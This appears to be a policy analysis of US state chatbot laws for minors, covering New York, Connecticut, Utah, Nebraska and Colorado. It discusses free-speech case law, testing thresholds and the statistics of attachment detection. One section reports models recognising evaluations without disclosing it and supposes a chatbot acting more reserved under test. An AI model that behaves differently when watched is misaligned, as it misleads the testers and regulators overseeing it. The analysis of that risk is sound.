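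One argument is that a duty should apply to every chatbot if it can prevent serious harm and barely interferes with ordinary use. A crisis protocol, which refers users who mention suicide to a hotline, meets both conditions. Someone can mention suicide to any chatbot, as Adam Raine did to ChatGPT, and a student asking about grammar would not see the referral. A time limit interferes much more with ordinary use, so it makes sense only for products whose main danger is long use.

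This compromise still requires defining a companion, with the problems that brings, but less depends on the definition. The difficulty is deciding which duties should apply to every chatbot and which only to companions. A ban on romantic role-play with minors, for example, would place almost no burden on a homework assistant, even though it seems written for companion apps. If the test is how much a rule burdens general assistants, several of the rules about relational behavior could apply to every chatbot.

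### What the companies and youth groups support

OpenAI changed sides on state regulation within about a year. In 2025 it argued that state AI laws would cause confusion and cost too much to follow, and it favored a national approach. In January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) announced a joint California ballot measure with OpenAI that replaced their competing proposals. The measure would have required age assurance and barred manipulation of children through emotional dependency or simulated romance. On August 28, OpenAI (2026) told Newsom that it "strongly supports" SB 1119, the bill that became Adam's Law.

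OpenAI helped shape the bill in talks that were sometimes heated, according to Forlini's sources familiar with them. Late amendments narrowed the circumstances in which families could sue, and Gizmodo reported that it was unclear whether Altman had any role in them. OpenAI's support shows that the operator of the most popular assistant can accept substantial duties toward minors. It doesn't show that a small company could afford to meet those duties, or that OpenAI accepts that ChatGPT is a companion chatbot.

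Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic took part in the same talks. Forlini reports that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the bill's requirements because it doesn't allow users under 18. Google's position is less clear. It has voiced support for chatbot bills in several states, including some that would have exempted assistants inside other products. This suggests that it accepts rules for chatbots but prefers narrower coverage.

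The Young People's Alliance, a youth group, endorsed S9051. Its director, Sam Hiner, said that young people don't want their friends "sucked into addictive chatbots," and blamed companies' pursuit of engagement. That complaint could also apply to general assistants. But one group can't speak for all young people, and a student who relies on Inkwell might not welcome the limits.

### Is chatbot output protected speech?

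The First Amendment limits how governments can regulate speech. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided a First Amendment challenge to a companion chatbot law, so the best guides are a liability case and rulings on other media.

A language model has no recognized speech rights, so an operator would have to rely on its own right to decide what its product says or on its users' right to receive information. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway agreed in May 2025 that the company could invoke its users' rights, but she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbots' output was speech. The company had compared its product to video games and other protected media. Conway wanted to know how the product resembled them, and found that the company had not explained why words assembled by a language model count as speech.

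This ruling left open whether chatbot output is protected, although people sometimes cite it as deciding that such output has no protection. It came before either side had presented evidence at trial, and it doesn't bind other judges. The case settled before an appeals court could consider the issue.

Operators have better support in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court held that games are protected speech and that minors have speech rights of their own. California had studies linking violent games to aggression, but the Court found no proof that the games caused harm. A state could have the same trouble defending a ban on warmth, because the trial by Kirk and colleagues found more attachment but no measurable effect on health. A ban on encouraging a child to harm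 herself would be much easier to defend.

In *Brown*, the Court faulted California for restricting violent video games but not other violent media. An operator could make the same complaint about a law that forbids "I missed you" on Replika but allows it on ChatGPT. If the state instead covers every chatbot, it restricts a lot of harmless conversation, and operators can challenge the law as too broad.

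**Editorial choices.** *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws limiting how social media companies moderate posts. The Supreme Court said that choosing and arranging what appears in a feed can be protected expression. Keith Fentonmiller argues in Techdirt that the design choices behind large language models make them "legally indistinguishable from video games and social media."

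That goes further than the rulings do. OpenAI makes something like an editorial choice when it trains ChatGPT to follow published guidelines. But nobody at the company chose the flattery of April 2025, which broke those guidelines. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that protection may be weaker when a company leaves such decisions to AI. Operators' positions are also inconsistent, because a company facing a claim over a death would like to say that no employee wrote the harmful sentence, yet would like to call the same kind of sentence its own expression when it faces a speech restriction.

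*Moody* made it harder to strike down an entire law, because a challenger must weigh the law's unconstitutional uses against its legitimate ones. In the Florida case, which is still going, a judge called the state's law "literally impossible" to obey but refused to decide the case without a trial, according to Techdirt's Masnick. S9051B bans sexual content and encouragement of self-harm as well as flattery, so it would probably survive a challenge to the whole law more easily than a tutoring company's challenge to the flattery ban alone.

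**Age checks.** In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. It used intermediate scrutiny, which asks whether a law serves an important purpose without burdening much more speech than necessary. It reasoned that a state may keep sexual material from minors, so the inconvenience to adults is incidental. The ruling supports age checks for an assistant's sexual features. It gives less support to New York's requirement that adults pass an age check before an assistant can offer them a personal opinion, because minors have a right to hear opinions.

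Lower courts disagree about how broadly *Paxton* applies. In June 2026, a federal appeals court sided with Ohio over the state's law restricting minors' use of social media. Masnick attributes the ruling to moral panic and sees it as a sign that age checks are spreading beyond pornography. The same month, a judge blocked the age checks and parental consent requirements in Nebraska's social media law but allowed a dashboard for parents, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026). The decision to allow the dashboard is a good sign for the parental controls in Adam's Law.

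NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, has since sued Vermont over a design law that takes effect in 2027. It argues that the law's age assurance rule would push websites to collect sensitive information from all users (Sugue, 2026, *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law*). An operator could make the same argument against S9051B.

### Why a flattery ban is harder to defend than a notice

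Courts normally apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, to laws that restrict speech based on its content. The state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. A ban on flattery looks content-based, because applying it requires examining what the assistant said. An operator could also argue that the state is favoring one view over another, since the ban would let Inkwell tell a student that her mediocre essay is weak but not that it is brilliant.

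The ban on personal opinions, which applies even when the student asks for one, has a similar problem. New York's best defense is that the ban prevents deception, because software has no opinions. That is persuasive for "I was thinking about you last night," which could mislead a child about what she is talking to, but much less so for "I think your second paragraph needs a source," which few people would read as a claim about the chatbot's inner life.

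New York could also argue that it is regulating a product feature, not speech. Arkansas tried to restrict features that social media companies know can be harmful, but a federal judge blocked its law in December 2025 for covering too much protected speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025). Minnesota has so far kept its ban on AI tools that make fake nude images. xAI challenged the ban, but a judge declined to block it in September 2026, citing the state's interest in protecting the public from sexualized images, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. New York would find it harder to show that compliments such as "Great question!" cause a comparable injury.

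A disclosure duty adds a statement to a conversation without changing the rest of it. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can generally require a business to give customers "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. "You are talking to AI" fits that description well, and a crisis line's number probably does too.

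Health warnings are legally riskier. In November 2025, a federal judge blocked a Colorado law that required social media companies to tell minors how their platforms affect health (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court*, 2025). The state has appealed. NetChoice (2026) cites that decision in its suit against a similar Minnesota law. In November, it also sued New York over warning labels that the state wrote itself (Foster, *NetChoice Sues New York*, 2026). A state that required ChatGPT to warn teenagers that chatbots damage friendships would face the same legal challenge, and would need better evidence than researchers have produced.

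## What would a rule based on capability or behavior require?

A state could restrict relational behavior in every chatbot without deciding which ones are companions, but it would have to define the behavior precisely and find out which chatbots engage in it. A rule based on capability alone would be too broad, because almost any chatbot that runs on a modern language model can act like a friend if a user tells it to. Along with Replika, the rule would cover office assistants and recipe helpers whose operators hadn't trained or filtered the ability out. A workable rule needs another criterion, such as how often a chatbot behaves this way, which features it has, who uses it, or how many people do.

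### Connecticut's discarded ban

Connecticut came close to passing a rule based on capability alone. Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026) describes an early version of the state's SB 5, which treated any AI model that simulates human conversation as an AI companion, with exceptions for some business and research tools. The bill would have barred operators from offering a companion to a minor if it was reasonably foreseeable that the companion was "capable of" any of eight things, including encouraging self-harm, engaging in romantic interaction, and putting validation of the user's beliefs ahead of accuracy.

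DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026), a law firm's alert, warned that such a rule might work as a ban on chatbots for minors, because it is hard to build guardrails that stop a language model from ever producing certain outputs. The warning seems right. Suppose the maker of Inkwell, the invented homework assistant, runs 10,000 test conversations and finds three in which Inkwell praises a student's wrong answer to please her. The company has now proved that Inkwell is capable of this and can hardly call the next case unforeseeable, so it might have had a better defense if it had not run the tests.

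Senators rewrote the ban in April, before the bill passed, so it did not become law. The final text, Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), requires an operator that knows or has reason to believe that a user is a minor to have measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent a list of behaviors. It also narrows the definition to systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can sustain a relationship, which puts Connecticut in the same group as Washington. Tobey and colleagues group Connecticut with the states whose laws cover anything that simulates conversation, and they describe the "capable of" ban as current law. The mistake is easy to make because the official summary of the amended bill, Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5 (File 338, as amended by Senate "A")* (2026), kept the old wording in its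 headings and described the new duty only in the body.

Under the rewritten law, compliance depends on what an operator has done about a model's behavior, so Inkwell's maker can test as much as it likes, and one bad reply doesn't prove a violation. The law's weak point is that it doesn't say whose "industry standards" apply. Tobey and colleagues report that several organizations, including Common Sense Media and the Better Business Bureau, are working on voluntary standards. Until such standards are in wide use, a company may argue that the standard is whatever its competitors do.

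### Choosing the trigger

Two other bills from 2026 based coverage partly on who uses a chatbot and how many users it has. Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1083* (2026) and Utah's HB 286, reproduced in WritingPartners' *H.B. 286 Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), defined a "covered chatbot" as a service that gives human-like responses, that minors are foreseeably likely to use, and that has at least a million monthly active users. ChatGPT meets all three conditions.

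The bills placed duties on different companies. Nebraska's applied to chatbot providers with at least $25 million in annual revenue. Utah's applied only to companies that had trained a very large model of their own and earned at least $500 million. Utah's bill would therefore have covered ChatGPT but not a popular romance app that used OpenAI's model, even if the app's teenage users were very attached to it. A companion law would cover the romance app and might not cover ChatGPT.

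A great advantage of a user count is that nobody has to interpret the word "friend." Nebraska's bill directed the attorney general to review several of its definitions every year and to favor those that are simple to apply and that someone other than the developer can verify. Those are good criteria for any trigger, but California's phrase "capable of meeting a user's social needs" is hard to apply and hard for outsiders to verify.

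But the number of users is a poor measure of the risk to each user, though it does indicate how many people a chatbot could harm. Neither bill would have covered a companion app with 900,000 teenage users. Legislators could avoid this by applying a few basic prohibitions to chatbots of every size and requiring assessments and reports only from large ones. China's measures similarly apply to services of any size but require a new safety assessment once a service has enough users.

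Neither bill passed. In a February 12 letter, the White House called Utah's HB 286 "unfixable" and said it went against the administration's AI agenda, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Utah House then set the bill aside without a final vote, Utah Public Radio (2026) reported. Nebraska's legislature postponed LB 1083 indefinitely on April 17, according to LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026). Both bills also regulated catastrophic risks from advanced AI, so their failure is weak evidence of what legislators thought of the chatbot provisions.

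### Describing the behavior

The shortest list of prohibited behaviors comes from Public Citizen's *Model State Law*, a text that the advocacy group offers to legislators. It applies to any generative AI chatbot and would keep three "human-like" features from minors:

- **Feeling simulation**, in which the chatbot presents itself as having humanity, sentience, emotions or desires.
- **Relationship simulation**, in which it simulates an attachment to the user or presents itself as a friend, romantic partner or therapist.
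- **Companionship nudging**, in which it prompts the user to come back for emotional support.

The model law has no rule on flattery or personal opinions. It lets a company store only information that is necessary for a legitimate purpose and doesn't conflict with the user's best interests, but it doesn't stop a chatbot from drawing on earlier conversations. It would therefore interfere with schoolwork much less than New York's twelve features would. Inkwell could probably keep its notes on the Dust Bowl essay, and it could write "I think your second paragraph needs a source," but not "I'm so happy you passed!"

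The model law says that a company "shall ensure" that minors don't get these features, with no allowance for reasonable effort. A minor could sue for $100 to $750 per incident, or actual damages if greater. If Inkwell told each of 10,000 students once that it was happy for them, its maker could owe between $1 million and $7.5 million.

In *Concepts in AI Governance*, Berrick and Gray (2025) distinguish a chatbot's manner, or "personality," from its use of personal data, or "personalization," and note that the two often overlap. The distinction is useful because an inspector can usually find a claimed feeling by reading a single reply, but has to examine stored data to learn what a chatbot remembers. The two may also have different effects. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warmer manner increased attachment, while access to earlier chats changed little. A legislator worried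 about attachment should probably restrict manner first.

Bills in Utah and Nebraska addressed the risk that a chatbot would do something to a minor that would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress if a person did it. Courts have long experience judging human conduct this way. But this standard would not cover attachment that builds up through hundreds of mild replies, because a person who tells a friend "I missed you" is not being reckless.

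Some phrases in enacted laws are too vague to test. Colorado's law requires reasonable measures against responses that simulate "emotional dependence or isolation from real-world supports." Connecticut's forbids output designed to foster "inappropriate emotional dependence," which the act doesn't define, as Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* points out. Connecticut's law also covers a chatbot that simulates distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a minor signals that she wants to leave. That provision is much clearer, because two people who read the same transcript would usually agree on whether this had happened.

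Before enacting a definition, drafters could test it by having several people apply it to the same hundred transcripts. If the readers often disagree, operators won't know how to comply either. Using software to read the transcripts doesn't solve this problem, since the two AI judges that Singh and colleagues used gave different counts of how many assistants encouraged a bond significantly more under pressure.

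The clear item in Connecticut's act covers such techniques only if they are "intended to extend interaction." An operator can reply that its model learned the technique in training and that nobody intended it. A behavior rule works better if it describes the output and the situation and does not require intent.

### Choosing the tests and the threshold

Each prohibited behavior needs a test suited to how it causes harm. To measure whether a chatbot is capable of encouraging suicide, testers should try hard to make it do so, since a desperate teenager may do the same and one success could be fatal. For flattery or statements like "I missed you," it makes more sense to measure how often they appear in ordinary conversation, because the harm comes from repetition. Researchers have already built benchmarks of both kinds, some of which simulate a user over a dozen exchanges.

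The tests should use the finished product. Inkwell's instructions, memory and voice all affect what a student hears, and assistants can behave differently in their apps than through the developer interface.

Someone then has to decide how many failures are too many. New York's S9051B prohibits a feature that generates listed output "at any point," which in effect sets the threshold at zero. Testing can't prove that a language model meets that standard. If an assistant gets through *n* test conversations without a failure, the tests support, with 95 percent confidence, only the claim that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*:

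- 300 clean conversations support a rate below 1 percent.
- 3,000 support a rate below 0.1 percent.
- 30,000 support a rate below 0.01 percent.

If users start a million conversations a day in which such a failure is possible, a failure rate of 0.1 percent would mean 1,000 failures a day, even though the assistant had passed 3,000 tests in a row. These figures also assume that the test conversations resemble real ones. A legislature that wants a threshold has to choose a number it can defend and testers can feasibly check. It should expect some failures from any chatbot warm enough to be pleasant.

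### Matching the duty to the result

Companion laws generally impose the same package of duties on every chatbot they cover. A rule based on test results could be more selective:

- If a chatbot encourages self-harm in any test, the operator has to fix it before release.
- If it makes departing users feel guilty more often than the threshold allows, the operator has to fix the behavior or keep that version away from minors.
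- If it is merely warm, the operator publishes the results so that parents and researchers can compare products.

Under this arrangement, a homework assistant that passed the test would face no daily time limit, and a romance app that failed would not be exempt just because its company called it an assistant. Public Citizen's model law includes a version of the second step, since it lets a company offer minors an alternative without the restricted features.

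Fixing a chatbot can also hurt people who are already attached to it. Public Citizen warns legislators that abrupt changes have set off mental health crises in dependent users, and recommends giving companies time to wind down existing use while they refuse new users. The warning applies to assistants too, since some people grieved when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Companies have to fix dangerous behavior right away, but they can usually phase in a change of tone.

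Colorado may soon show how this works under an enacted law. According to Seyfarth, a law firm, the state's chatbot act targets general-purpose services offered to consumers and permits, but does not require, the attorney general to write chatbot rules. The factors in the August draft rules, such as testing and monitoring, would also apply to an operator's "reasonable measures" against simulated dependence. The rules would take effect on January 1, 2027. The public hearing was on October 26, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). The department does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

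### Who tests, and how often

An operator knows its product best but also has the most to lose from a bad result, so a rule that relies on the operator's own tests needs some outside check. The Utah and Nebraska bills relied mostly on public disclosure. A large company would have had to publish a plan for protecting children, describe how it used third parties to assess the risks, and report any serious incident involving a child to the state within 15 days. Utah's bill allowed penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. But neither bill set a passing score, so a company could have published poor results and released the chatbot anyway.

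Both bills also required a new summary of the risks when a company put a new or "substantially modified" model into its chatbot. The company's own plan would have explained how it decided which changes were substantial. A change to the chatbot's written instructions wouldn't have counted, because it doesn't change the model, so Inkwell's maker could have added a flirtatious persona without publishing a new summary. California's Adam's Law is better drafted on this point, because its test is whether an update materially changes what the chatbot does.

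Running the full set of tests after every change would be expensive, because companies update popular assistants so often. An operator could instead run a short fixed set after each change, including changes to instructions and memory, and the full set when it replaces the model. The operator has to run the short set on the combined version that users will get, because changes that look harmless separately can cause trouble together, as in GPT-4o's April 2025 update. A regulator could also run its own tests on unannounced dates.

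A second Utah bill, HB 438, would have required companion chatbot companies to arrange independent evaluations of their safety protocols, according to the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026). It passed the House 68 to 1 but did not pass the Senate, Ungovr reports. Connecticut has a more modest pilot program, in which the state may approve up to five outside organizations to verify that companies comply with its AI and privacy laws, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research.

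| Text | What brings a chatbot in | What the operator would have to do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut SB 5, early version | Simulating human conversation | Keep minors off any chatbot foreseeably capable of eight harms | Replaced before passage |
| Connecticut SB 5, final version | Human-like responses and the ability to sustain a relationship | Take industry-standard measures against listed behavior toward minors | Law, effective January 1, 2027 |
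| Utah HB 286 | Human-like responses, likely use by minors, a million monthly users and a very large developer | Publish and follow a child protection plan | Not passed |
| Nebraska LB 1083 | The same three conditions, and a provider with $25 million in revenue | Publish and follow a child protection plan | Not passed |
| Public Citizen's model law | Being a generative AI chatbot | Keep three human-like features from minors | Model text |
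| Colorado's draft rules | The definition in the state's chatbot law | Show effective safeguards, testing and repairs | Proposed under an enacted law |

### Weeks of conversation

Most tests of relational behavior last for a few exchanges, but attachment can take weeks to develop. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warm manner increased attachment even though its appeal mostly faded over the month. A one-session test would have detected the appeal but not the attachment.

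The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would treat exchanges that regularly resume after pauses as one continuous interaction, even across separate threads or chatbot profiles. The definition is for timing reminders, but testers could also use it to decide which exchanges to evaluate together. If Inkwell turns affectionate only in the third week, its maker should have to test interactions that last that long.

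Software can simulate a month of daily chats with Inkwell in an afternoon, with the memory feature on, to test whether its manner changes over time. Only a study of real people can show whether students become attached to it, because simulated students have no real friendships to neglect. A month-long trial before each release would often take longer than the release stays in use, so regulators will probably have to combine quick tests before release with slower studies afterward.

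### Models that recognize a test

A test is also less informative if the model can tell it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, cites British government tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions. The UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, reported more broadly in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) that its pre-release tests show several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems getting weaker.

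Neither finding concerns how a chatbot talks to a lonely user, so they don't show that assistants act less affectionate when inspectors test them. But a model may easily recognize a test in which a simulated teenager mentions a breakup, declares her love and threatens to leave within ten messages. If the model then becomes more reserved, it will pass, even though it would fail if it behaved as it does with real teenagers.

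Testers can make this less likely by using messages that real people wrote, as Huang and colleagues did. They can also compare the results with a sample of real conversations. If Inkwell says it misses the student in 0.1 percent of tests but 2 percent of real chats, the tests are misleading, whatever the reason.

### Watching users for attachment

An operator could look for attached users directly instead of running artificial tests. OpenAI already estimates how many people show signs of attachment to ChatGPT, and a law could require operators to find such users and help them. But heavy attachment is rare, so even a good detector would mostly flag people who aren't heavily attached.

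Suppose an assistant has 1,000,000 users, of whom 0.2 percent are heavily attached. A detector catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else:

- Attached users: 1,000,000 × 0.002 = 2,000
- Attached users flagged: 2,000 × 0.95 = 1,900
- Other users flagged: 998,000 × 0.02 = 19,960
- Total flagged: 1,900 + 19,960 = 21,860

Only 1,900 of the 21,860 flagged users, or about 9 percent, are attached. The detector also misses 100 attached users. For half of its flags to be correct, it could flag only roughly 0.19 percent of users who aren't attached, about a tenth of the current rate.

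A second detector would help if its errors differed from the first one's. If it were equally accurate and its errors were independent, requiring both detectors to flag a user would keep the flags on 1,805 of the attached users and about 399 of the others, so about 82 percent of the remaining flags would be right. In practice the errors would probably overlap. For example, both detectors could wrongly flag a novelist who writes love scenes with ChatGPT every night.

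Whether 9 percent is acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. A suggestion to take a break would waste a few seconds for each of the 19,960 people wrongly flagged. Locking an account or messaging a parent could do real damage, so neither should happen because of a flag alone.

Colorado's draft would require operators that measure suicidal thoughts to use a method that researchers have tested for sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of affected people the method catches (95 percent in the earlier example), and specificity is the share of unaffected people it correctly doesn't flag (98 percent). The draft's examples include the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale and one question from a depression questionnaire. These instruments depend on people's answers to set questions, so their accuracy doesn't automatically carry over to software that reads chats.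 The draft names no validated method for measuring attachment to a chatbot.

Detection also reduces privacy, because software has to read everyone's conversations to find the relevant few. Berrick and Gray warn that people tell chatbots intimate things, that systems can infer more over time, and that this information can make users targets for criminals and law enforcement. The record that detection creates may be more sensitive than anything the user typed, for example if it labels a 16-year-old "emotionally dependent."

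A regulator can avoid much of this by asking for a rate instead of a list of names. If 2.186 percent of a sample is flagged and the detector's error rates are known, simple arithmetic recovers the true share:

(0.02186 − 0.02) ÷ (0.95 − 0.02) = 0.002, or 0.2 percent

The operator could discard the individual results once it had counted them. But the estimate depends heavily on the detector's error rates. If the detector flags 2.1 percent of unaffected people instead of 2 percent, the same sample implies that only about 0.09 percent of users are attached, less than half as many. The operator would have to measure the false alarm rate very precisely before anyone relied on the result.

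### What regulators would need

Standard tests would let a regulator compare ChatGPT with Replika, which no published study has done properly. One narrow example is RealityTest, which the UK AI Security Institute released in June 2026. It checks whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked, in text and speech across five languages, and is based on how real users raise the subject. It seems feasible to build a similar test of how chatbots respond when users say goodbye, or whether they claim to have feelings. Regulators would have to keep some questions secret so that companies couldn't train their models on the answers.

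They would also need access to the product as a minor sees it, including its instructions and memory settings, and to earlier versions in case the company has already replaced a harmful one. Totals from real conversations would show whether the tests predict what happens in actual use. Anthropic already lets outside researchers work with such totals, but it does so voluntarily.

The state needs someone who can rerun a test and recognize a weak one. In the United Kingdom, a public body called the AI Security Institute tests leading systems before and after deployment, mainly for security risks, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Utah's HB 286 would have created an account, financed partly from penalties, to pay for technical advisers and specialized equipment. Connecticut's amended bill required the attorney general to set up a technology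 fellowship with a nonprofit organization, but only "within available appropriations," so the program depends on whether the office has money for it.
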